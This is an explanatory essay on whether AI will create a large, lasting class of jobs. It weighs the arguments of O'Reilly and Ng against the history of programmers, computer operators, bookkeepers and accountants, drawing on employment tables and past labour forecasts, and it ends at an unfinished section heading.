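# Will AI create a new class of jobs, as computing did for programmers and accountants?

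## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, draft contracts and reconcile accounts, and economists disagree about what this will do to employment. One side argues from the history of computing. Employment of programmers and accountants grew for decades, although many people had expected computers to reduce it. Meanwhile, employment fell among clerks, bookkeepers and the keypunch operators who typed data onto cards. If AI follows the same course, it will remove some office work and create a large class of jobs for people who build AI systems, adapt them to particular businesses and maintain them.

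### The parallel with programming

The publisher Tim O'Reilly states the parallel clearly in his February 2025 essay *The End of Programming as We Know It*. He starts with the people who connected physical circuits for each calculation. After them came programmers who flipped switches to enter binary code, then programmers who used assembly language (short readable commands that correspond to the machine's basic operations), then users of Fortran, COBOL and later Java, in which one line can do the work of many machine instructions. Windows supplied the code for running printers and disks, which every computer maker had previously needed its own engineers to write. WordPress let people who could not program put up a website. Each change made an older skill much less valuable, yet he writes that there were more programmers than ever.

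His explanation is elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Better tools made software cheaper, and customers bought so much more of it that the industry needed more programmers, even though each of them produced more. The number of programmers needed equals the amount of programming that customers want divided by the amount that one programmer produces. O'Reilly supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive and that the opportunities for useful software multiply by twenty, so the world needs twice as many programmers. If demand rose only fivefold, it would need half as many. Assuming that the price of software falls in proportion to the labour it takes, the number of programmers grows only if the elasticity is above one. The conclusion depends entirely on the twentyfold increase, which is a supposition. He accepts that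 employment falls once customers have all the software they want, but he thinks programming is nowhere near that point.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, made a similar case a month later in its newsletter, The Batch (2025). He quoted Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel and Turing prizes and had predicted that "the programming occupation will become extinct". Ng places the forecast in the 1960s, when programmers were moving from punched cards to keyboards and terminals. Programming was getting easier, and in Ng's view that made it a better time to start. Both men have a commercial interest in this view. O'Reilly's company runs conferences and a learning platform for programmers, and his essay ends by inviting readers to one of the conferences. Ng's letter ran above an advertisement for a DeepLearning.AI certificate.

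The parallel might break with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At every step on O'Reilly's list, a person still wrote the program. A language model can produce a program from a request in ordinary English, and for some purposes it makes the program unnecessary. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the computer scientist Matt Welsh gives the example of summarising an article, which language models do every day although nobody could write down the instructions for it. O'Reilly replies that the hard part is working out what a client's business processes are and getting the AI to follow them. He cites Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra builds AI customer-service systems and had to assign an engineering team to each client to do this. O'Reilly allows that AI may eventually do this work too.

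He was writing in early 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. In December 2026, AI agents (programs built on language models that work through a task in many steps, running code and using other software) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which the evaluation nonprofit rates each task by the time a human expert needs and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By March 2026 that length was about 12 hours for one Anthropic model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. These test tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most jobs. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research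 group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Three claims that people run together

In September 2026 a British news site ran the headline "AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs. Instead, 1 Million New US Roles Have Emerged". The trouble with Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs* (2026) is the word "Instead". A million new roles and several million lost ones can perfectly well occur together. Three claims need separating:

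- AI creates some new jobs.
- These jobs form a large and lasting class.
- The new jobs make up for the ones that AI removes.

Few people dispute that AI creates some jobs. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, counts 13 job categories at his firm that didn't exist two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026). But Levie sells AI features to businesses, which gives him a reason to be optimistic about AI, and 13 categories could mean only 13 people. Job adverts are a more neutral source. *Noise is Signal* (2026) searches their text for clusters that fit no established occupation. These include prompt engineers (who write and refine the instructions given to a model), agent systems engineers and AI safety specialists. The clusters are small, with 118 adverts for prompt engineers and 87 for AI safety.

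To be a large and lasting class, AI jobs would have to employ about as many people as programming or accounting does, and do so long enough for someone to train for the work and make a career of it. Early computing needed many keypunch operators, but the job did not last because later computers let other workers type data in directly.

Whether new jobs make up for the lost ones is a separate question from whether AI creates a new class of jobs. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they expect much of the growth in better-paid work to be in healthcare, construction and management, so new jobs could make up for lost ones without a large class of AI jobs. (McKinsey earns fees by advising companies on such changes.) *Agentic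 AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) identifies seventeen occupational categories in which AI agents create demand for people, yet in its middle scenario 116,000 positions disappear and between 58,000 and 93,000 replace them. The shortfall follows from the paper's assumption that new roles offset 50 to 80 percent of losses. The paper considers this range plausible based on earlier waves of automation, but nobody has measured it for AI.

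Even if AI creates as many jobs as it eliminates, the people who lose their jobs may not get the new ones. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that roughly 11 million American workers (range six to 16 million) may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites evidence that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. In his essay, O'Reilly draws on the historian James Bessen's work on the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, and reports that wages stayed flat or depressed for most of the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution. Mill owners kept the gains, and knowledge of how to use the machines well took decades to spread.

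### Which jobs count as AI-related

An AI-related job is one that mainly involves building, adapting, supplying or overseeing AI systems. Research engineers build them by designing and running the training of new models. Forward-deployed engineers adapt them by working inside a client organisation to fit an AI system to its operations. *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) describes such engineers working in banks, hospitals, ports and factories in Singapore, and Taylor calls much the same role "agent engineer". Other workers supply the data and physical plant that AI depends on. They include data annotators, who are paid to label, write or grade examples that developers use to train or test models, and the crews who build data centres, which house the computers that models run on. Those who oversee AI systems check what the systems produce. A safety evaluator, for example, tests whether a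 model will give dangerous answers.

A single total for all these jobs hides differences in how they grow and how long they last. Only a few companies train leading models, so that workforce may stay small however widely AI spreads. Demand for people to adapt AI should grow with the number of customers, at least until the systems can adapt themselves. Construction work on a data centre ends when the building is finished.

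AI-related work also differs from new work, which means job titles or tasks that did not exist at a chosen earlier date. A prompt engineer's work is both. An electrician wiring a data centre has an AI-related job in an old occupation, so more of these jobs would benefit electricians but would not be evidence of a new kind of career.

A lawyer who drafts contracts with AI, or an accountant who uses it to check invoices, is a fifth case and should not be counted with the other four. The lawyer's training is still in law, the client still pays for legal work, and the job would exist without AI. If using the tools were enough to qualify, the number of "AI jobs" would rise as the tools spread, even if no employer hired anybody. The increase could be very large, since Ramírez and colleagues find that demand for "AI fluency" has risen elevenfold since 2022. Some statements of the parallel with computing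 also confuse using new tools with holding a new kind of job. O'Reilly predicts that experts in other fields will become programmers with the help of AI, and that the people out of work will be those in every role who don't. Ng similarly advises marketers and recruiters to learn to code. They may both be right about which skills will pay, but learning to code does not move a marketer into a new occupation.

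### A payroll department

A payroll department with ten clerks can illustrate the remaining terms. A task is one activity within a job, such as matching time sheets to payments, working out tax deductions or answering an employee who thinks their pay is wrong. An occupation, such as payroll clerk, is a recognised kind of work with its own skills, training and career path, and it consists of many tasks.

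The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the official list of occupations in the United States. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the 2018 version has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups, and a companion database called O\*NET records the tasks and tools of each. The list lags behind the labour market. *Noise is Signal* reports that a search of O\*NET for "prompt engineer" in June 2026 found no matching occupation, and that the top result was a catch-all category for entertainers and sports performers.

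Suppose the ten clerks work a total of 400 hours a week, and an AI system takes over 200 of those hours, mostly calculating and matching. This is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. But the system also creates new tasks, because people must look into the payments it flags as doubtful, correct its instructions when the tax rules change, and explain to employees why it docked their pay. Suppose these tasks take 60 hours a week. This added demand for labour is the reinstatement effect. The department now needs 260 hours a week, or six and a half clerks.

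The two terms come from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) summarises their central point, that long-run employment depends on the balance between the two effects. A new task adds to the demand for labour only while people do it better or more cheaply than machines, and this condition on reinstatement matters a great deal for AI. If next year's system can investigate its own doubtful payments, some of the 60 hours will be automated, as the 200 were.

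This sum leaves out two things. First, cheaper payroll may lead to more payroll, because the company decides to pay people weekly instead of monthly, or because small firms that used a spreadsheet start buying the service. This is elasticity of demand again, and economists have formal models of how it combines with displacement and reinstatement. Second, the new tasks may appear outside the payroll department. The forward-deployed engineer who installed the system works for the software company and might serve forty payroll departments. A researcher who studied only the payroll department would record the loss but miss her job.

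Exposure is a score for how far an occupation's tasks could be done, or are being done, with AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, uses the word more narrowly to mean the likelihood that AI will augment or replace an occupation's work, and keeps "usage" for what workers already do with AI. Several clerical and office occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current usage, so our payroll clerks might have a high score and no AI system yet. The scores are also uncertain, since some rest on human judgement and others on the judgement of language models, and they do not entirely agree.

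A high exposure score does not forecast job losses. With the same high score, the payroll department could shrink from ten clerks to six and a half, or keep all ten because the company wants more from it. Exposure studies are also limited in what they can show about whether AI will create a new class of jobs. As Brookings points out, they need occupations that already have employment data, although entirely new occupations could be a meaningful source of job growth. Prompt engineers, for example, had no occupational code as of June 2026.

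## Programmers from the 1950s to 2022

O'Reilly and Ng build their case on one occupation, programming. The first programmers wrote instructions in machine code, the computer's own language. A computer of the early 1950s did one very small thing at a time, such as copy a number from storage into the accumulator (the register where it did its sums), add another number, put the result back in storage, or jump to a different point in the program. Each instruction was itself a number, in which one part stood for the operation and the rest gave the address of the storage cell to use.

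To add up a hundred payments, a programmer chose memory cells for the payments, the running total and the count. She wrote instructions to add the first payment, store the total, raise the count by one, test whether it had reached a hundred, and jump back if it had not. Many machines had no index register (hardware that steps through a list), so the program had to change the address inside its own "add" instruction to reach the next payment. If she later had to insert a forgotten instruction, everything after it moved by one cell, and she had to correct every jump to the instructions that had moved.

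Assembly language removed some of this clerical work. On IBM's 704 computer, a programmer could write STO for "store what is in the accumulator" or TZE for "jump if the accumulator holds zero", and could give names to storage cells. A program called an assembler turned these codes and names into numbers. The programmer still wrote roughly one line per machine instruction. According to Backus (1978), whose team at IBM built FORTRAN, almost all programmers before 1954 worked in machine code or assembly language and spent much of their effort working around the machines' shortcomings. Many computers had no floating-point arithmetic, for example, so programmers had to keep track of where the point fell in every number.

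### What FORTRAN and COBOL took over

In April 1957 IBM made FORTRAN available to every organisation that had a 704. Its users wrote formulas in something close to ordinary algebra. One solution of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0 takes a single line:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `**` raises a number to a power and `SQRTF` takes a square root. A translator program, now called a compiler, read the line and produced the machine instructions. It made decisions that programmers used to make, such as which storage cells to use and what order to do the operations in. It calculated B/2 once, although it appears twice in the formula, and squared the result by multiplying, because the general routine for powers was slower. Adding the hundred payments took only two statements, one to begin a loop and one to add a payment to the total. The translator supplied the counting,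 the changes of address and the jump. Backus reported in the 1958 paper *Automatic Programming* that one FORTRAN statement produced seven machine instructions on average.

At the time, programming meant producing the machine's instructions, so having a machine produce them was called "automatic programming." Backus described its purpose as making it easy to do a desired job on a computer. This required a language in which the user could state the job naturally and briefly, and a way for the computer to carry it out. Earlier systems had tried this, but their programs often ran at between half and one-tenth of the machine's normal speed. FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. The FORTRAN translator took two and a half years and about 18 person-years of work to write.

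Backus also saw FORTRAN as a modest case of machine thinking, since a person who turns a complicated task into an efficient program is certainly thinking. Soon after FORTRAN appeared, he expected that progress in what was then called the mechanisation of thought would let people ask for programs "with increasing ease and brevity".

Backus wrote that languages for commercial data processing were still too rigid, and that speed mattered more in that work than in scientific work. In 1959 a committee of computer makers and users, with the support of the US Defense Department, began designing COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language). A COBOL programmer could write `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING GROSS-PAY`. The programmer described each file and record once, in a separate part of the program, and the compiler worked out where every item was and how to move it. A company could also, in principle,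 keep its programs when it bought a different maker's computer.

### What managers hoped to save

With assembly language, programming and debugging usually made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem, according to Backus. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, kept careful records and found that a finished instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. These figures imply that the total cost fell by 38 to 56 percent, if machine time stayed the same. Both sources were interested parties, since Backus worked for IBM and the Service Bureau Corporation was an IBM subsidiary. But customers took up FORTRAN quickly, and within about a year it was producing more than half of the machine instructions at about sixty IBM 704 installations.

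Managers also wanted to depend less on scarce programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray argue in *Software as Labor Process* that high-level languages such as FORTRAN, which are further from the machine's own code, reflected companies' worries about the supply, training and management of programmers. At a 1954 conference in Detroit, speakers noted that the United States had only 2,000 mathematicians with doctorates in 1951 and already had between 2,000 and 4,000 jobs in computing. The System Development Corporation, which wrote software for the SAGE defence system, trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts itself between 1956 and 1961. At one point, service bureaus in New York gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release. The two historians warn that most surviving records come from managers, so the programmers' own view of the shortage is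 largely missing.

FORTRAN and COBOL did not end the shortage. A 1967 study counted 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more, and Fortune magazine thought programming was probably the best-paid technological occupation in the country. The shortage continued partly because easier programming made new kinds of program practical. Backus mentions a program for proving geometry theorems that its makers expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions, which they could get from fewer than 5,000 FORTRAN statements. People working on such programs felt they could hardly have written them in machine code. Computers were also becoming cheaper, faster and far more numerous, and every new installation needed programs. It is impossible to tell from the number of programmers alone how much of the demand came from better languages and how much from better machines.

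The people entering the occupation changed as well. In the early 1950s employers looked for mathematicians, because the first computers did mostly scientific calculation. Then businesses bought computers for accounts and payrolls. A review of the decade's research found that a degree in mathematics was not significantly related to performance as a programmer. Employers turned to aptitude tests, private computer schools and their own training courses, though according to Ensmenger and Aspray they were often unsure what they were looking for.

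### Whether compilers abolished the "coder"

Many accounts of this period describe a programmer who planned the work and drew a flowchart, and a lower-status coder who translated the chart into machine instructions until compilers took over that job. The story is attractive as a precedent for AI because it suggests that machines will do the routine work and leave the design to people.

The division comes from a report by Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, which separated the mathematics and the flow diagram from the coding. Goldstine knew how the US Army had calculated its artillery tables. Mathematicians prepared the method, and human computers followed printed sheets line by line. It was natural to expect programming to divide in the same way.

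Historians who have searched the trade magazines, conference records and job lists of the 1950s find little sign that coders, who would turn flowcharts into instructions, were a separate occupation from programmers. UNIVAC, an early computer maker, planned in 1949 to have both. In 1951, when its computer was ready, a UNIVAC representative told a customer that the company employed only operators and programmers. At a conference at MIT in 1954, eight of more than fifty participants said that their groups separated the two jobs. The US Department of Labor listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing in 1959, and none consisted of turning flowcharts into instructions. The list included a "coding clerk", but this person converted information from reports into codes for the machine to process.

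Much of the talk about coders came from Grace Hopper, who ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department and was promoting its compilers. In a 1954 paper, she presented the coder's task as the first human operation the computer would replace, though she conceded that nobody had ever clearly separated coders from programmers. Three articles by Hopper and her colleagues contain 60 percent of the mentions of human coders in two leading trade magazines between 1954 and 1960.

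Job lists are limited evidence because they record titles, and a junior programmer in a large office may have spent nearly all day coding whatever her title was. Eight groups at the MIT conference did separate the roles of programmer and coder. Even so, for most programmers the compiler took over tasks within a job they kept, rather than eliminating an occupation below theirs.

### The computer workers of 1970

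Other computing occupations fared much worse. Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974) made the best early count in *Computer Manpower Outlook*, a study by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's main source of employment figures. They counted workers whose jobs existed because of the computer itself, but not engineers, sales clerks and others who used one as a tool. They also forecast each occupation's size in 1980.

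| Occupation | 1970 | Forecast for 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypunch operators | 300,000 | 235,000 | −22% |
| Programmers | 176,500 | 250,000 | +42% |
| Computer and peripheral equipment operators | 150,000 | 275,000 | +83% |
| Systems analysts | 102,700 | 165,000 | +61% |
| Data processing machine repairers | 36,000 | 72,600 | +102% |
| All computer occupations | 765,200 | 997,600 | +30% |

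Computer operators set up the equipment, started each job, watched the control console and kept the records. Systems analysts studied business or scientific problems and put them into a form that programmers could work from. Keypunch and computer operators together numbered 450,000, or 59 percent of everyone in a computer occupation.

The US Census Bureau's total for 1970 is also 450,000, but this is a coincidence, because it counts a different set of people. *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016) traces the workforce from 1970 to 2014 using the 2010 definitions, which leave out keypunch and computer operators. The 1970 Census had only three titles for computer work: programmers, systems analysts, and a remainder called computer specialists. BLS, which merged the last two, counted 279,200 people under the same three titles.

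That leaves about 170,000 people in the Census figure who held none of the three titles. They appear to be workers whom the 1970 Census put in other categories but whose duties would count as information technology (IT) by 2010 standards. The Census Bureau's *The Increasing Complexity of IT Occupations* (2016) confirms that other workers did some of these tasks at the time. Managers of computing departments are a likely example, since the 2010 list has a title for them and none of the 1970 titles covered them.

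By Beckhusen's definitions, the number of IT workers rose from 450,000 in 1970 to 781,000 in 1980, 1.5 million in 1990, 3.4 million in 2000 and 4.6 million in 2014. Their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 2.9 percent. The number of occupation titles rose from three to twelve, but this did not produce the growth, because the series applies the same definitions to every year by splitting each old occupation among the new ones at fixed rates. For example, the 2000 figure for computer network architects is 26 percent of the people in one old category plus 2 percent of those in another. The figures are therefore estimates, especially for single occupations, but no plausible error in the rates could account for a tenfold increase.

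None of the twelve titles is for a keypunch operator or a computer operator. Most computer jobs in 1970 were therefore in occupations that later shrank drastically or vanished, and anyone who starts with programmers misses this. Critchlow and colleagues explain that when an airline put terminals in its ticket offices, the ticket agents entered the sales themselves, so nobody at the computer centre needed to punch them onto cards. Of 21 workplaces that had installed terminals, seven had already reduced their keypunch staff. One manufacturer's representative expected people outside computing to do 90 percent of all terminal work. Computer operators lasted longer, but operating systems gradually took over starting and monitoring programs, and desktop computers needed no operator.

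### The forecast for 1980

Critchlow and colleagues expected the number of programmers to grow by 42 percent over the 1970s, which was slow compared with the previous decade, when computer jobs as a whole had more than quadrupled. They expected slower growth partly because hardware was getting cheaper and staff more expensive, which gave computer makers a strong incentive to reduce the number of people needed to run their machines. Critchlow and colleagues also expected simple languages to let ordinary employees bypass programmers, companies to buy standard packages instead of writing their own software, and programs that wrote other programs to arrive. But they also expected people to find new uses for computers, and more complicated systems to need more specialists.

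The forecasters interviewed officials at seven computer manufacturers. Most expected better software to reduce the demand for programmers. One thought that software that wrote software would stabilise the number of programmers. Another disagreed, because somebody would still have to design the overall system.

Professional computer work grew faster than forecast. The forecast implied an increase of 49 percent for programmers and systems analysts together between 1970 and 1980. Computer specialists, the group that contained both, grew by at least 75 percent between 1972 and 1980 alone, adding more than 200,000 workers. Beckhusen's series shows an increase of 74 percent over the whole decade.

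The result for programmers alone is less certain. The table in Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) shows the number of mathematicians and information technologists doubling over the decade, from 157,000 to 317,000. It groups programmers with technicians, and that combined group grew by only 28 percent. Slower growth among technicians could have lowered that figure, so the table doesn't show whether 250,000 was too low for programmers. Systems analysts could have accounted for much of the error.

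At the time, even 42 percent might have looked optimistic. *Enumerating full-time programmers*, an article in Communications of the ACM, used the 1970 Census and official wage surveys to estimate that there were 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973, well below earlier reports. It recommended that colleges consider whether their many programming courses were justified on vocational grounds. The field went on to grow for several decades.

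BLS forecasts from this period tended to expect too little change. In *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, Carey and Kasunic (1982) checked a wider set of projections that BLS had made in 1970. The 15 fastest-growing occupations all grew more than projected, and BLS had failed to foresee the decline in 12 of the 18 occupations that shrank. Carey and Kasunic could check only 64 of 160 occupations, mainly because the Census Bureau had changed its definitions in the meantime. Forecasters who rely on past staffing patterns may have similar trouble with AI, and could again project too few jobs in some occupations and too many in others.

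### Later attempts to do without programmers

Fourth-generation languages spread in the late 1970s and 1980s. With one, a manager could ask a database for last month's sales by region in a line or two, without writing out the steps for finding and adding the records. CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools followed in the 1980s. Users drew diagrams of a system's data and processes, and the tools checked the diagrams and generated some of the code. In the 1990s, visual tools such as Microsoft's Visual Basic let people build a program's windows by dragging buttons and boxes onto a form, then write code only for what each button should do.

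All of these took over real work, much as FORTRAN had. But a diagram detailed enough to generate a whole program takes about as much thought to draw as the program takes to write. Someone still had to decide what should happen when a customer cancelled half an order, and make the new system work with the old ones. The IT workforce, as Beckhusen counts it, more than doubled in the 1990s, as the personal computer and then the internet created uses for software that few people had planned for in 1974.

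### Programmers and software developers

Counting only people with the title "computer programmer" misses the growth in programming jobs after 2010. BLS estimates that their number fell from 363,100 in 2010 to about 147,000 in 2022, while the number of software developers rose from 913,100 to nearly 1.6 million.

The official definitions, which Beckhusen reproduces, treat software developers and programmers as different jobs. Developers analyse what users need and design the software, while programmers write and test code "from specifications drawn up by software developers". One example title for a programmer is "Computer Language Coder". This is roughly the distinction that Hopper drew in the 1950s, and the occupation nearest to her coder was the one in decline.

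In practice, most people who write software do some of both, and "developer" or "engineer" has become the more fashionable title. In The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, Ensmenger suspects that the number of programmers fell after 2000 partly because the official categories multiplied and some programmers were counted under a new one. He notes that BLS also changed its categories and methods in 1983, which makes any long series for programmers unreliable.

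The numbers put a rough limit on how much a change of label can explain. Programmers lost about 216,000 jobs between 2010 and 2022, and developers gained about 680,000. If every lost programming job had merely become a developer job with the same duties, that would account for about a third of the developers' gain. Moving people between the two titles can't affect their combined total, which rose from about 1.28 million to 1.74 million, or 36 percent. (Some of the remaining growth could still come from relabelling in other categories, such as systems analysts.)

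Household surveys show a much smaller fall in the number of programmers than BLS does. Beckhusen's shares for 2014 imply about 440,000, and Data USA's *Computer programmers (Legacy)*, a web page that republishes Census survey data, gives about 429,000 for 2017. In these surveys people describe their own work, whereas BLS relies mainly on employers. A person who has written code for thirty years may call herself a programmer while her employer reports her as a software developer, so the size of the decline depends partly on who reports the job.

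Some of the decline in the number of programmers is probably real. American companies moved part of their routine coding to countries with lower wages, which reduced the number of programmers in the United States without any new technology. There is also less need for a separate programmer once a developer can write and test a feature in the time it used to take to write a specification for someone else. These counts end in 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so they can't show how language models have affected developer employment.

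### People who came to program without the title

The forecasters of 1974 were right that easier tools would let other workers bypass programmers. Critchlow and colleagues already found engineers, accountants and production workers using minicomputers (small, cheap computers that did a single job) as ordinary work tools. One workplace in their survey had found it cost-effective for all its computer staff to know some programming. Spreadsheets later let people write small programs, such as a formula that calculates overtime only when hours exceed forty, though few would call that programming.

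In 2005, Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers estimated that by 2012 over 55 million people in American workplaces would use spreadsheets or databases, and over 13 million would say they programmed at work. Official projections pointed to fewer than three million professional programmers. The 13 million is a loose estimate because it depends on what people mean when they say they program. But even if the true number were half that, amateurs would outnumber professionals by more than two to one.

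The number of professional programmers kept growing anyway. A payroll manager with a spreadsheet no longer needed a programmer for a simple report, but her company was buying payroll software that hundreds of programmers had written. The 1974 forecast correctly identified one way demand for programmers would fall, but it underestimated how much more software people would want. Economists treat this as a question about the elasticity of demand.

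### How far the parallel can go

The history of programmers shows that an occupation can grow after machines take over its main task. Compilers took over writing machine instructions, which had been most of what programmers did, and the number of people who produced software for a living rose for the next six decades.

The history of programmers doesn't establish that occupations grow when machines take over their tasks. Carey and Kasunic report that employment of telephone operators fell in the 1970s, although BLS had expected it to grow slowly. The forecast was 181,000 too high, mainly because BLS underestimated how fast telephone companies would reduce the share of operators in their workforce. People who cite programmers as the model for AI have picked a case they already know turned out well, and pessimists could cite telephone operators with equal justification.

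Better languages, cheaper computers, the growth of large companies and government spending on defence all arrived together, so no one can be certain how FORTRAN alone affected the number of programmers. There might have been even more programmers if each had remained as slow as in 1955, but this is unlikely because better languages made it practical to write programs that were hardly possible in machine code. AI may break the pattern of programmer numbers growing as tools improve, since a language model, unlike a compiler, can often write the program itself.

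Computer operators are perhaps the most useful warning that a fast-growing new occupation may not last. Their numbers grew by at least 75 percent between 1972 and 1980, making them one of the fastest-growing large occupations in the country. They had their own title, training and career path. An economist in 1980 could reasonably have counted operators and programmers together as a large new class of jobs that computing had created, but only the programmers' jobs lasted. Prompt engineers and forward-deployed engineers have a much shorter record than computer operators had in 1980.

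## Bookkeepers and accountants from adding machines to accounting software

Accounting is the other occupation that people cite as a precedent for AI. Machines took over much of bookkeepers' work, while employment of accountants grew. Accounting was already a separate occupation before the first computer.

A bookkeeper records a business's transactions. Each one changes at least two accounts, so when a customer pays a $200 bill, the bookkeeper adds $200 to cash and subtracts it from what the customer owes. She copies each entry onto the ledger page for its account (this is "posting"), works out the new balance, and checks at the end of the month that the two sides of the ledger agree. An accountant decides how to treat the transactions and interprets what they show. For example, she might decide whether to count the whole cost of a van this year or spread it over the eight years the company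 will use it. She also prepares annual statements and tax returns, and may audit other companies' books.

In a small nineteenth-century firm, one man often did both the bookkeeping and the accounting. According to *The Changing Genderization of Bookkeeping in the United States, 1870–1930* (1996), the two separated in the same decades that women moved into bookkeeping. In *Science of Accounts*, McMillan (1998) connects the rise of the accounting profession to a belief, which he finds in the bookkeeping manuals of the time, that accounts were a science.

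### Machines for the ledger

The first office machines helped clerks add. Wootton's *The Comptometer and the Burroughs* covers the two leading makes between 1885 and 1915. On a Comptometer, the total changed as soon as the clerk pressed a key. A Burroughs printed a list of the figures she had entered, which she could compare with the invoices.

Bookkeeping machines, which spread from the 1910s, combined an adding machine with a typewriter. The operator inserted a customer's card, keyed in the old balance and typed each new charge or payment. The machine printed the entries, calculated the new balance and kept a running total for the whole batch. If that total didn't match the total of the day's invoices, the operator had mistyped something. By 1930 most large American companies kept their accounts by machine.

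An employer who bought an adding machine could split the bookkeeper's job. A senior bookkeeper, usually a man, marked each invoice with the account it belonged to. Machine operators, usually young women on lower pay, did the posting, which took far less time to learn than keeping a full set of books. The National Research Council's *Machines Instead of Clerks* (1987) dates the "feminization of bookkeeping" to the years from 1910 to 1950. The machines were probably not the only cause, since women's move into bookkeeping began before adding machines were common. *The Changing Genderization of Bookkeeping* also points to economic, social, demographic and educational changes.

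Mechanisation did not reduce the number of bookkeepers, at least after 1950. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) converted four censuses to a single set of occupational definitions, as far as the records allowed.

| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 744,000 | 973,000 | 1,633,000 | 1,804,000 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 66,000 | 113,000 | 166,000 | 218,000 |
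| Billing clerks | 32,000 | 45,000 | 113,000 | 118,000 |
| Bookkeeping and billing machine operators | 27,000 | 54,000 | 67,000 | 37,000 |
| Calculating machine operators | 19,000 | 39,000 | 37,000 | 18,000 |

The number of bookkeepers grew by 143 percent in thirty years, while total employment grew by 71 percent. Businesses were multiplying, and each one kept more records. Clerks produce and pass on the information that manufacturers use to coordinate production. *Technology, Complexity and Information* (Michaels, 2006) finds that an industry's production technology affects how many clerks it needs. Hunt and Hunt estimate that about 3 million of the 4 million clerical jobs added between 1972 and 1982 came from general economic growth, another 600,000 from the growth of industries that used many clerks, and at most 450,000 from industries using more clerks for their size than before.

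Only the machine operators declined, and some of that decline may reflect a change in job titles. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, imagines someone who starts as a stock clerk, becomes a "posting machine operator" when the firm begins tracking stock with posting machines, and retires as a stock clerk after software replaces the machines.

### One changed figure on paper

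Accountants still planned by hand, on large ruled sheets called spreadsheets. Suppose an accountant in 1978 prepares a budget with a column for each month and one for the year, and rows for sales, materials, wages, rent, commission at 5 percent of sales, total costs and profit. The owner then asks what would happen if the company raised its prices by 2 percent and sold the same quantity.

The new price changes sales, and therefore commission, total costs and profit. She erases those four rows of 13 figures, 52 in all, and works them out again. She adds the profit row across and checks it against the profit at the foot of the year's column. If the two differ, at least one figure is wrong and she has to find it. If this budget feeds into a master sheet for the whole company, she must correct that too. In an interview with Goldstein in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*,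 Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant, recalled that a single change could take a day.

In 1978, Dan Bricklin, a former programmer studying at Harvard Business School, watched a lecturer rework a table of figures by hand on a blackboard. He and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, an electronic spreadsheet that went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979. An accountant using VisiCalc could type a formula into a cell. To calculate January's commission, she might enter `+B2*.05`, meaning 5 percent of the sales figure in cell B2. The program displayed the result but kept the formula, so when she changed the sales figure, it recalculated the rest of the sheet within seconds. Lotus 1-2-3 soon replaced VisiCalc as the market leader, and Microsoft Excel later replaced Lotus 1-2-3.

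The spreadsheet removed the erasing and the arithmetic, but the accountant still had to choose the rows, find out how commission worked and judge whether customers would accept a higher price. She now also had to check the formulas, because a wrong one spread through the sheet as quickly as a correct one. According to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, JP Morgan lost $6 billion partly because a cell in a risk model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

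### The demand for "what if"

When each new version of a budget cost a day's work, an owner might ask for two or three. When it cost almost nothing, he could ask what would happen if he hired more people, borrowed more money or charged less. By 1997 spreadsheets could answer many such questions at once. Lacher (1997), in *The Power of Spreadsheets*, describes tables that show profit at many combinations of sales and fixed costs, and a tool that works backwards to find, for example, the increase in sales that would raise the return on equity by 2 percent. (Lacher was an accountant who sold spreadsheet consulting.)

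Faster analysis doesn't automatically mean more work for accountants. Evans gives the example of a discounted cash flow, which estimates what a business is worth today from the cash it should produce in future. If the calculation takes thirty seconds instead of a week, companies will want more of them, but not the 4,800 times as many it would take to fill a 40-hour week. Accountants stayed busy because clients also wanted different work, such as comparing several plans and explaining why one was riskier. As Evans says, accountants kept their title while their job changed.

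This is the reinstatement effect, and it helped accountants because a person still had to choose the assumptions and interpret the results. Goldstein's example of Sneider, the first registered owner of VisiCalc, shows how this happened in one practice, but one interview can't show how common his experience was.

### The figures of 400,000 and 600,000

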